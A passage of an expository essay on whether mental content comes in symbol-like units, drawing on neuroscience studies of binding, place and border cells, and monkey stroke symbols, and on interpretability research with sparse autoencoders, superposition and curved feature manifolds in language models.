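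On this view, the network learns systematic combination in the same way that it learns irregular patterns. Nastase and colleagues point out that "make" accepts almost any adjective ("made her happy", "made her worried"), while "drive" mostly takes ones that mean losing one's composure ("drove her crazy", but not "drove her sad"). A linguist would look for a rule that covers both verbs, but the network learns how people use each one, even where the usage looks like it follows a rule. Programs with handwritten rules worked only in narrow domains. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, for example, followed English instructions to move blocks around in a simulated world.

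The success of language models refutes one reading of Fodor and Pylyshyn, that a network has to start with symbols to handle sentences like "John loves Mary". But fluent output doesn't show whether a network has symbols after training, because training could have produced something much like Smolensky's bindings.

This doesn't mean that brains do the same thing. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes an fMRI brain-imaging study, published in *eLife*, of sentences whose meaning depends on word order, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The study suggests that language models organise the meanings of such sentences differently from people. fMRI measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue that each contain a huge number of neurons, so it can show that brains distinguish the two sentences but not how they do it.

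An earlier fMRI study by Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene (2015) gives a hint about how. They found two neighbouring patches of the left temporal cortex, one carrying information about who did something and the other about whom it was done to, whether the sentence was active or passive. This would be a special case of the tensor product. If lover is (1, 0) and beloved is (0, 1), "John loves Mary" becomes (2, 1, 1, 3), with John's numbers in cells 1 and 3 and Mary's in cells 2 and 4. Each role then has its own cells, and each person is still represented by a pattern of activity across them.

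### Binding by timing

A third reply keeps a dedicated group of cells for each symbol. In 1981 the theorist Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that the brain links symbols by making their cells fire at the same time. In "John loves Mary", the cells for John and for the lover would fire together, those for Mary and the beloved would fire a few milliseconds later, and the two pairs would keep alternating. "Mary loves John" would use the same cells but pair Mary with the lover and John with the beloved. This solution suits the mapping claim best.

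A timing code also cannot, on its own, distinguish some sentences. In "John loves Mary and Mary loves Bill", the neurons for John fire with those for *lover*, those for Mary fire with both *lover* and *beloved*, and those for Bill fire with *beloved*. "John loves Bill and Mary loves herself" would produce the same pattern. People follow chains like the first sentence easily, so a timing code needs some extra mechanism to represent them.

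The evidence that the brain groups features through synchronized firing is mixed. In 1989 Wolf Singer's laboratory reported that cells in the visual cortex of cats tend to fire in synchrony when they respond to parts of the same object. In 1999 the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon objected that synchrony could at best mark which cells go together, after some other process in the brain had determined the grouping.

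### Cells that behave like predicates

Many researchers set the language of thought aside because they couldn't see how neurons would implement it. Kazanina and Poeppel reply that the main ingredients have been visible for years in the cells that rats use to navigate.

Kazanina and Poeppel's best example is the border cell, which fires when a rat is right next to a boundary on a particular side. They treat it as a predicate, BOUNDARY(X), which is true when the patch of space X that the cell covers contains a boundary. Border cells fire at walls of different colours and textures, including new walls on first encounter. One went on firing along the same edge when experimenters removed the walls and left a 60-centimetre drop. Another stopped firing at a wall when experimenters raised it so that it no longer blocked the rat's path. Object cells, similarly, fire next to any object, familiar or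 not, even in the dark. Their firing doesn't indicate which object it is. Kazanina and Poeppel suppose that other cells do that, which would separate roles from fillers.

Kazanina and Poeppel then look for cells that combine information. Some cells fire only when, for example, a rat is at a border and facing north, but these have a fixed meaning and can't produce new thoughts. They put more weight on a rarer type that fires when the rat is in a certain place and facing a certain way. When the rat moves to a new environment, the cell keeps its preferred direction but responds to a new place. They conclude that the cell must be computing the combination of place and direction anew, and that a similar cell could represent "purple book" and then "orange book". In this scheme, concept cells would be the names that fill the slots in each combination.

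The invariance is impressive, and the comparison with predicates is fair, but the step to a language of thought is much weaker. A border cell's X isn't really a slot, because nothing else in the rat's brain can put a different place into it while the rat stays in the same box. The cell works like a label meaning "boundary here". A cell whose place changes from one environment to the next behaves a little like a variable, but it doesn't fit well as a symbol, because a symbol is supposed to keep its identity.

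The larger gap concerns order. The binding problem, which is how to track who fills which slot, arises for LOVES(John, Mary) because its two slots aren't interchangeable, whereas a conjunction such as "at a border and facing north" means the same in either order. Kazanina and Poeppel list predicates with several slots among their open questions, along with negation, "or", and words such as "any". They suggest that mirror neurons, which fire whether a monkey grasps something or sees another monkey grasp it, correspond to GRASP(x, y). But a cell that fires no matter who does the grasping carries no information about who did it, so it can represent the predicate but can't bind anyone to x.

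In people, the closest thing to separate roles and fillers comes from Bausch and colleagues, who found that neurons for items cooperate with neurons for contexts. Among 3,109 neurons from 16 patients who compared pictures in different contexts, 597 responded to particular pictures and 200 to the context. This is a kind of binding, but it pairs one item with one context, so there is no second participant that could swap places with the first.

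### Whether neurons are the right hardware

Kazanina and Poeppel extend an argument by the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who attributes symbolic computation even to insects. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. His *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* separates several hypotheses that usually share one name. The most modest is that some mental representations are language-like, with parts that work as subjects and predicates and combine into sentences. Fodor's classical version adds that the brain processes these representations as a digital computer does. A nonclassical version keeps the language-like representations but holds that the brain processes them nondigitally.

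Defenders of the classical version often say that neuroscience is only about how the brain implements its programs, so its findings can't be evidence against the programs themselves. Piccinini answers that a program can run only on hardware with a suitable architecture, which is why a mechanical clock can't run a word processor. If neurons can't process strings of digits, then a theory that requires them to is false. In earlier work with the biophysicist Sonya Bahar, he argued that neurons don't process such strings, because what matters about a train of spikes is mostly its rate and timing, which vary by degrees. He therefore rules out the classical version, and thinks the evidence supports a version that covers only the human abilities that go along with natural language.

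This is a good argument against McCulloch and Pitts, who treated each spike as a digit, but it is less decisive against Fodor. The voltages in a transistor also vary continuously, and a computer is digital because its circuits push every voltage towards one of two levels. Similarly, even if single neurons have graded responses, populations of neurons could still be discrete if circuits pushed their joint activity towards one of a limited number of patterns. Experiments are needed to find out whether any brain circuits do this.

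### Sums and directions

Two groups have looked for combination in the words people hear, and what they found is geometry.

Katlowitz and colleagues borrowed their hypothesis from language models. They propose that a population's response to a word is the word's own response plus a weighted sum of the responses to the words before it:

response to word *t* ≈ r(*t*) + w₁ r(*t* − 1) + w₂ r(*t* − 2) + …

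A sum like this can be sensitive to order. If the earlier name gets a weight of ½ and the verb is ignored, the vectors used before for John and Mary give Mary + ½ John = (2, 3.5) for "John loves Mary" and John + ½ Mary = (2.5, 2.5) for "Mary loves John". But "Mary is loved by John" also gives (2.5, 2.5), even though the lover is now John. To prevent this, the weights would have to change with the grammar, as they can in a language model. The sum also has no separate slots for the lover and the loved, so a readout can't recover the lover from it as it can from a tensor product.

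The team recorded 356 neurons, nearly all in the hippocampus, from ten patients who heard the same 47 minutes of stories that Yan and Hayden used. The weights that best fitted the neurons correlated with those for GPT-2 at 0.23 on average, at the best-matching layer and window. Individually, 16% of the words showed a significant match. The team inferred the GPT-2 weights with the same fitting procedure it used on the neurons, rather than taking them from the model's own attention mechanism, so any quirk of the procedure would make the two look alike. When the team repeated the analysis on a fifth of the test data, the effect of earlier words was no longer significant, which they attributed to the smaller sample.

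Samuel Nastase reviewed the first version of *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* and published his review in *Open reviews* (2026). He is sympathetic to the hypothesis, but his main reaction was "Convince me this isn't just temporal autocorrelation." Temporal autocorrelation, a source of false positives that the team itself warns about, would make a response look like a blend of recent words even if the brain blends nothing. The team had tested significance by shuffling words, which destroys the slow drift in the shuffled data but not in the real data, so the real data tend to score higher. Nastase suggested sliding the whole sequence of words along the recording instead, which keeps the drift and breaks only the match between the words and the recording. He also found some of the effects very small. In a later draft, the team estimated that the signal for a word's position in its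 clause explains only about 1.5% of the variation in the neurons' activity.

The other study concerns analogies. In the 1970s psychologists proposed that concepts are points in a mental space, and that in "king is to queen as man is to woman" the step from king to queen is the same as the step from man to woman, so the four points form a parallelogram. Wu et al. (2021) had used fMRI to look for this arrangement in people's brain activity. Zhu et al. looked for it in single neurons, which they recorded in the hippocampus and two frontal areas while people listened to podcasts. They found consistent directions for these steps across fifteen kinds of analogy, including gender, number and opposites.

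Among pronouns, going from "I" to "me" changes the grammatical case, and going from "I" to "we" changes the number. Zhu et al. found that these changes can be made in either order, so "I" to "me" to "us" and "I" to "we" to "us" end in the same place. Neurons most involved in one kind of analogy were less involved in the others, so the cells are partly specialised.

Reusable directions are a kind of part, so this modestly supports the units claim. But a parallelogram doesn't require any symbol for *female* or *plural*. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) studies why the same arrangement appears in word vectors built only by counting which words occur near each other. Roughly, if "he" is five times as common near "man" as near "woman", and also five times as common near "king" as near "queen", then the two pairs differ by the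 same amount on a logarithmic scale. Any system that tracks how people use words, including a brain, should produce some parallelograms. English plurals also mostly end in the same sound, and Puffay and colleagues found hippocampal cells that respond mainly to sound, so part of a shared "plural" direction might reflect that sound.

Even with better data, addition alone also couldn't distinguish the dog that bit the man from the man who bit the dog, because it gives the same result in either order. The steps can come in either order for the same reason.

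### Strokes that monkeys reuse

The best evidence for symbols in neurons comes from two macaques that learned to draw. In *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex*, Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues (2026) set out three requirements for a neural symbol. Its activity must stay the same when irrelevant details change. It must be discrete, so that an in-between stimulus gets one symbol or another, not a blend. And the same activity must recur when the symbol is used in new combinations.

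The monkeys traced shapes such as circles, zigzags and chevrons on a touchscreen to earn juice. Nobody told them how to move, and each monkey settled on its own stroke for each shape. The team then gave them three tests.

When a shape appeared in a new place or at a new size, each monkey drew it with its usual stroke. When the team showed images that changed in small steps from a U to a circle, the drawings switched abruptly. The monkey drew its U for the first few images and its circle for the last few, and for one image in between it sometimes drew the U and sometimes the circle. The monkeys also drew complex figures they had never seen, on the first attempt. Over 74% of the strokes in these new figures matched the monkey's own repertoire, and fewer than 21% matched the other monkey's.

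The last test included a control for the possibility that the monkeys were recombining pieces of movement smaller than whole strokes. The team made up artificial strokes that resembled a monkey's own in either half but not overall. Fewer than 43% of the strokes in new figures matched these artificial strokes. The unit does seem to be the whole stroke, whereas the argument from systematicity could not show that *John* is a unit.

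Meanwhile the team recorded from eight areas of frontal cortex, with about 48 units in each. Only the ventral premotor cortex did well on all three tests. A decoder trained there to identify the planned stroke at one location on the screen also worked at other locations, while activity in a nearby prefrontal area mostly reflected the location. When the image was ambiguous between the U and the circle, activity moved towards the pattern for the stroke the monkey was about to draw, but more slowly than for clear images, as if two patterns were competing. Activity before a stroke was much the same whether the monkey drew only that stroke or a larger figure containing it.

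That competition provides the discreteness that a digital system needs and that Piccinini's argument seems to rule out. The discreteness appears in the joint activity of a population of cells, as the comparison with a transistor would suggest, even though each cell's firing rate varies continuously.

Tian and colleagues haven't shown that each stroke has its own neurons. Some units fired most for one stroke wherever it appeared, but the analysis concerns patterns over the whole sample, and 48 units are too few to say whether the rest of the area divides up the same way. They also didn't stimulate or silence the cells, so nobody knows whether the monkeys need this activity to draw. A stroke might also be a motor plan that the monkey can shift and scale, without being a symbol in any richer sense. People can write the same letter with a pen or with a foot in the sand, but both monkeys drew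 with one hand, so repeating the experiment with the other hand would be a useful test.

A sequence of strokes also needs an order, which roles can provide. In January, the same team posted a follow-up, *Neural representation of action grammar structure in primate frontal cortex*, which Schenkman (2026) describes in *Cortical area remixes macaques' knowledge blocks to solve new problems*. Monkeys learned to draw all the copies of one shape, then all the copies of a second, then all of a third. For a figure with two circles, three dashes and a chevron, the right order is circle, circle, dash, dash, dash, chevron. The number of each shape varied from figure to figure, and the monkeys got new figures right the first time.

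Here the pre-supplementary motor area stood out. Its activity encoded which group the monkey was on and how far through the group it was. It also encoded the slot "first shape" regardless of which shape filled it, which is role-filler independence in Kazanina and Poeppel's sense. So one area seems to encode strokes and another slots. How the brain joins them is unknown, which is the binding problem in a form that experiments can address. If the brain uses a tensor product, some cells' response to a circle should depend on its slot, and a readout should be able to recover the circle from any slot. If it uses a timing code, cells for the circle and cells for its slot should fire in synchrony. Recording from both areas with electrodes while a monkey draws could test both predictions.

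*The neural basis of thought symbols identified for the first time*, from Rockefeller University, where the team worked, makes the finding sound broader than the paper does. Tian and colleagues write of "action symbols", and point out that these may lack properties of human symbols, such as reference that works in both directions. A child who learns that a picture of a dog goes with the word "dog" can also go from the word to the picture. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* tested this with brain imaging, by teaching people and monkeys pairs in one order and then presenting them in the other. With the order reversed, people's brains still responded differently to correct and incorrect pairs, but monkeys' brains did not, even after the researchers redesigned the pairs to suit the monkeys and rewarded them for learning. Monkeys can evidently combine strokes in new ways, as people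 combine words, but this result gives some reason to doubt that a stroke stands for anything as a word does.

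## The units of representation inside artificial networks

Researchers recorded only a small sample of neurons in the drawing monkeys and silenced none of them. In an artificial network, they can record every unit while the network processes any input, set any unit to any value, and rerun the same input to see what changes. If content comes in elementary units that map onto neurons, artificial networks ought to be the easiest place to find them.

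An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. Its activity is a single number, comparable to a firing rate.

### One neuron, one meaning?

Some artificial neurons respond to something easy to name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that in the mid-2010s, researchers inspecting language networks neuron by neuron found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of the current line. The nearest counterparts to concept cells are in CLIP, an OpenAI vision system that learned to match pictures with captions. Goh (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described CLIP neurons that respond to the same subject in several forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, an image of the word "spider", and pictures or drawings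 of Spider-Man, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. OpenAI compared it to the human neuron that responds to Halle Berry.

Even this neuron groups different things, spiders and Spider-Man, by association, as many human concept cells do. Most artificial neurons are much harder to label. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described an image-classifier neuron that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons, called polysemantic, turned out to be the norm, so researchers stopped treating the single neuron as the natural unit.

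### Five features in two units

Superposition is a leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built very small networks to see when it happens. One network had to compress five features, some of which mattered more than others, into two units and then recover them. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon.

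The pentagon's readout is more reliable when features are rare. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while the others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, measuring the activity along each of the five directions gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and a threshold is enough to pick out feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are present together, the readout gives 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which lies between them, so it detects the one feature of the three that is absent. Two or more features coincide in only 8% of cases if each is present a tenth of the time, but in 81% if each is present half the time.

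These experiments show that superposition can arise from ordinary training. They don't show that it also occurs in large networks, because Elhage's team chose the features in advance, and nobody knows what the features of a large network are.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the units of representation in an artificial network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the activity of the first as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, which has four steps.

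1. The **encoder** takes the activity x, a list of numbers, and computes a score for each dictionary item as a weighted sum of those numbers.
2. A **threshold** sets low scores to zero. The scores that survive are the activities f of the features.
3. The **decoder** holds one direction per item. It multiplies each direction by its feature's activity and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂.
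4. **Training** adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises having many active features.

This is nearly the loss function that Olshausen and Field used on photographs. The main difference is that the encoder computes the activities in one step instead of searching for the best ones for each input.

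The threshold matters, for example, when only feature 1 of the pentagon is present and the autoencoder has the correct five directions.

| Rule applied to the scores | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Length of reconstruction (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set negatives to zero | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.19 |
| Subtract 0.31, then set negatives to zero | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Keep scores above 0.4 unchanged, set the rest to zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

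The first rule finds two features that aren't there, the second finds the right one but makes it too weak, and the third gets both the feature and its strength right. Another common rule, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the highest scores.

Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The activity they decomposed is a list of 768 numbers, and in the largest dictionary about 44 features were active at a time. To label a feature, researchers read the text that activates it most, or have a language model read it and write a description.

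### Turning a feature up

The best-known demonstration came in 2024, when a team at Anthropic led by Adly Templeton trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. When the team held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge.

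In Pohl and colleagues' terms, this shows functionality, because the rest of the network responds to that direction. It is also more precise than microstimulation. But ten times the normal maximum is far outside the network's ordinary range, and the direction could still be a blend. Pushing along a mixture of "bridge", "San Francisco" and "landmark" would produce much the same behaviour as pushing along one elementary item. Similarly, stimulating the grandmother's neurons doesn't show whether the code is localist or distributed.

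### Bigger dictionaries, different features

Researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the network's true units. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique and complete and its items can't be divided further. **Feature splitting** was an early sign that dictionaries might not meet this standard. In 2023, an Anthropic team led by Trenton Bricken found that a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

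To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed, and if it got worse, the feature duplicated something already there. New features tended to have directions whose overlap, or cosine similarity, with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By that measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary (43%) were new, including one that was active for the phrase "make sure".

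The larger features could also be broken into parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary to describe each feature as a combination of about four items from a list of 2,304. The Einstein feature broke down into items for science, famous people, Germany, electricity, space, and words starting with a capital E. The rugby feature's parts included Ireland and words starting with R. When a language model saw only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein feature probably contains information that this list leaves out.

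The sparsity penalty, which grows with total activity, helps explain why big dictionaries contain compounds. Suppose blue and square have directions at right angles, each with an activity of 1, for a total of 2. A single "blue square" direction halfway between them reaches the same point with an activity of only 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with room for nine items can therefore lower its loss by listing the nine coloured shapes instead of the six properties, though the coloured shapes are not elementary, even if they are easy to label.

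### Two runs, two dictionaries

A separate problem is that training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data can produce different dictionaries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a sparse autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, are guaranteed to yield about the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of its items. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, showed that real ones fall far short of this. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder to a partner in the other and counted the pair as shared if both the encoder directions and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

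In Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared between training runs. In Llama 3 8B, which is some fifty times larger, 30% of about 131,000 were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had good labels, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. The older type of autoencoder, which penalizes total activity, shared more features between runs than the TopK type.

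In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, with 16,384 features each, on GPT-2 to see which features recur. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. Agreement was higher than in Paulo and Belrose's study, probably in large part because the dictionary was smaller.

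Removing some of the stable features, those that kept reappearing, damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also responded to spelling more often. Their descriptions mentioned a substring in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features, taken together, span much the same region of activity space in every run. They compare this to choosing different axes for the same plane, as with the two pairs of apple neurons. The evidence for a shared region is weaker than it sounds, because the unstable features effectively fill about 60% of the 768 available dimensions, and any two regions that large will overlap a good deal. A classifier trained to tell unstable from stable directions in one run did almost as well on another, which is stronger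 evidence.

### The case for true features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that real elementary features exist and that imperfect dictionaries disagree because each recovers a different part of the list. They prove that if a network's activity is a sum of a few separable features, and the features occur in enough combinations, then the true dictionary is the only efficient one. Any smaller dictionary that still describes everything exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

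They prove from the same assumptions that larger dictionaries should recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. They test this prediction on two models that turn texts into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

- About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Principal components, an older method that looks for uncorrelated directions, mostly shared close to none.
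- Some general features that disappeared as dictionaries grew came back in still larger ones.

The last prediction is the most interesting because it contradicts the usual account of splitting. In the 512-feature dictionary, one feature was active for nearly all of the inputs beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 features, each pair of letters had its own feature, and the general "a" feature was active for only 24% to 39% of those inputs. In the largest dictionaries, a general "a" feature reappeared. The drop at intermediate sizes disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more features at a time, so the splitting seems to come largely from a sparsity limit that is too tight.

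This may explain much of the conflict with Leask and colleagues. In their dictionaries, the average number of active features stayed between 42 and 44 as the size grew from 3,072 to 98,304, whereas Peng and colleagues raised the limit on active features from 32 to 128. A dictionary limited to few active features has to combine several simpler features into one. Still, 30% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries did not persist, and even if a theory that assumes separable features can explain a match between dictionaries, other theories may explain it too.

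### Atoms, and what they miss

Hu and colleagues take a different route in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, by first defining what a true unit would be and then measuring how close the candidates come. A set of directions counts as atoms if every activity pattern is a sum of at most K of them and if they meet the overlap condition derived earlier, μ < 1/(2K − 1). This definition leads to two scores. **Fidelity** is the share of variation in the activity that the units reproduce. **Stability** is the largest share of feature pairs and inputs for which the overlap condition holds, after setting aside the most similar pairs and the inputs with the most active features. (Stability in this sense concerns one dictionary and says nothing about whether a second training run would find the same one.)

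Neurons necessarily score high on fidelity, because the network computes with them, but they score low on stability. Published sparse autoencoders do better on stability and worse on fidelity. Hu and colleagues argue that the remedy is to give each feature a threshold, as in the third row of the pentagon table, but to apply it in both directions, so that a feature can be active with a positive or a negative sign. They reason that a direction and its opposite are geometrically equivalent, so an encoder that accepts only positive scores chooses arbitrarily between them. The scores below are percentages for Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, processing Wikipedia text.

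| Dictionary | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, a published set (about 16,000 features) | 72 | 68 |
| Negative scores set to zero | 75 | 86 |
| TopK, 50 active features | 89 | 39 |
| TopK, 20 active features | 80 | 85 |
| One-sided threshold | 95 | 98 |
| Two-sided threshold | 97 | 99.8 |

The two-sided version scored highest on both measures in all eight combinations of model and data, including two image generators. In Gemma its lead over the one-sided version was small, but in one image generator the one-sided version's stability fell to 64.

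These figures are less impressive for two reasons. First, stability depends heavily on how few features are active. With exactly 50 active, it is the share of pairs that overlap by less than 1/99. Cutting the number to 20 relaxes the limit to 1/39 and more than doubles the score. Second, even a stability of 99.8% allows 0.2% of pairs to exceed the limit, so in a dictionary of 221,000 features, each one may be too similar to up to about 490 others.

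Hu and colleagues then asked whether atoms correspond to human concepts. HowNet, a database built by experts, describes the meanings of words with about 2,500 primitives called sememes, such as *district*, *morning* and *Malawi*. For each sememe, they looked for the atom whose activating entries best matched the entries HowNet describes with that sememe. In Gemma 2 2B, on average, 69% of the entries that activated the best atom belonged to the sememe, but they covered only 23% of the sememe's entries. Combining atoms raised the coverage to 99%, with 62 atoms needed on average. Only about 1% of sememes had something close to an atom of their own. Matching *Malawi* took two atoms, which were also active for "Kwacha", the country's currency.

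If this is right, the network has elementary units, but they are finer than the primitives that linguists proposed, and a human concept is a pattern over many of them. The design makes it hard to be sure, because each layer's dictionary for this test had about 147,000 features but was trained on only about 123,000 word entries. A dictionary that large could break almost any category into small pieces. Repeating the search with random lists of words in place of sememes would show how much of the result comes from the dictionary's size.

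### Features that curve

All of these methods assume that a feature is a direction, and that moving along it increases or decreases some property. Many properties, such as the day of the week, don't vary in amount.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, averaged the activity of Llama 3.1 8B over texts that varied in one respect, such as the day, the temperature or someone's age. The averages lay on smooth shapes. The days of the week formed a loop, and colours formed a curved surface with hue running in a circle. When the team gradually moved the activity from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output also shifted smoothly from Wednesday to Thursday, so the shape affects the model's behaviour.

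If the seven days are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, each is about 51 degrees from the next. Adding Thursday's direction at full strength to Wednesday's activity gives a point halfway in angle between the two days, but 1.8 from the centre, where no day lies. Turning up a single feature therefore pushes the network's activity off the curve, and Bhalla and colleagues think this is why steering with single features so often fails or has strange effects.

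Curves also give a simple reason why dictionaries are unstable. A circle lies in a plane, and three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to reach any point on it using positive amounts. Seven directions, one per day of the week, work too, and so do twenty. All of these dictionaries reconstruct the activity perfectly, so they have the same reconstruction error, and the random starting point may determine which one is learned. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders tend to mix the two strategies, with some features covering a small stretch of a curve and others repeating the same stretch. Labels for single features are then misleading, and the researchers had to group features by how often they were active together before the shapes reappeared.

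*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) is the most detailed case. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives text as a sequence of numbered chunks, which do not directly show how long a line is. One test sentence ended with "also called" at the 42nd character of a 50-character line, leaving room for "tin" but not "aluminum" as the next word.

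In a dictionary of 10 million features, the team found ten that tracked the position in the line. One was active between roughly the 35th and 55th characters and another between the 45th and 65th, with wider ranges further along the line. About two were active at any moment. But the network's average activity for each count from 1 to 150 also traced a single twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variation. The ten features lie at points along this curve, and interpolating between neighbouring features recovers the counts in between.

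Gurnee and colleagues then ran a kind of test that nobody has managed in a brain. They erased the six dimensions that carry the curve, which badly damaged the model's predictions where a new line came next but had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the activity for one count with that for another within those dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. The network therefore represents the count in a specific six-dimensional region, but no single neuron or feature within it stands for "42 characters". In the 2010s, researchers inspecting neurons by hand had found one that tracked line length, which shows how easily a neuron can look like the unit of representation when it is only responding to part of a larger structure.

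The ten counting features also recur in dictionaries of different sizes, so they would pass the persistence test that Peng and colleagues use as evidence for elementary features, even though each is an arbitrary-looking stretch of a continuous curve. Neighbouring features must also overlap a good deal, so they would fail the overlap condition for atoms unless these pairs were among the 0.2% that Hu and colleagues' score leaves out.

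### Blocks instead of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, adapted the autoencoder to such shapes. They group the dictionary's directions into small blocks and penalise the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions. Any mixture of directions within a block incurs the same penalty, so rotating the block's axes makes no difference. Two training runs could therefore find the same block with different axes.

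On artificial data made by adding together circles, spheres and other known shapes, the block versions recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. That test favours the block versions because the data follow the model they assume. The results on real networks are better evidence. In DINOv3, a vision network, the block versions gave a shorter description of the activity at the same accuracy, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. In an older image classifier, neurons that each seemed to detect curves at one orientation turned out to draw on a single continuous shape.

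Curved features weaken the claim that content is a list of separate items, like the letters of an alphabet, but they are compatible with the claim that it is built from discrete, reusable units. A network either uses its block for "day of the week" or doesn't, but the block also has a setting, the particular day, so it resembles a variable with a value more than a word. Some content, such as the identity of the Golden Gate Bridge, may need no setting, and nobody yet knows what share of a large model's features are of each kind.

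### What carries over to brains

Artificial networks bear on the mapping claim because they can have reusable parts, whose effects researchers can switch on and off, even though most of their neurons respond to a jumble of things. A polysemantic neuron in the human hippocampus is therefore not evidence against elementary units. Finding a Jennifer Aniston cell also doesn't show that the rest of the temporal lobe is organised in the same way, since CLIP has a Spider-Man neuron even though most neurons in that kind of network have no clear label.

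The shapes of these representations may also be similar in brains. Gurnee and colleagues compare the counting features to place cells. The features respond to wider ranges at larger numbers, which is also typical of how animals perceive quantity. Fel and colleagues point out that neuroscience moved from studying single tuned cells to studying groups of neurons and curved population activity before this part of AI research did.

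Much of the evidence about superposition comes from the residual stream, a running total that each layer of a language model adds to. Leask, Gerasimov and their colleagues decomposed this stream, which has no equivalent in the brain. Its numbers aren't neurons. They can be negative, the model incurs no penalty for using them, and no threshold applies to them individually, so none of the pressures that might push real neurons towards single meanings operate there.

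Researchers also have far less data from brains than from artificial networks. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion chunks of text and recorded every unit, yet two runs still disagreed on more than half of the features. Yan and Hayden had recordings from 498 of the many millions of neurons in the hippocampus, covering 7,346 words. A sparse autoencoder trained on recordings like those would produce a dictionary of features, and a language model could probably label them plausibly, but neither the dictionary nor the labels would show that the features are real.

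Researchers could test how much to trust such a dictionary before applying the method to patients. They would take a language model with well-studied features, such as those that count characters, and have it process the podcasts the patients heard. They would record as many of its neurons, chosen at random, as they record in patients, add noise comparable to that of spikes, and train an autoencoder on the result. If the known features don't reappear, neither finding nor failing to find them in human recordings would be evidence. Repeating the experiment with more neurons and more words would show roughly how large a human recording would have to be.

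## Systems whose every part is known

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied everyday neuroscience methods to a computer chip. Engineers understand the chip completely, so it is easy to see where the methods go wrong. The study also tests the idea that a full list of parts explains a system, because Jonas and Kording had access to every part, connection and signal in the chip.

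### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

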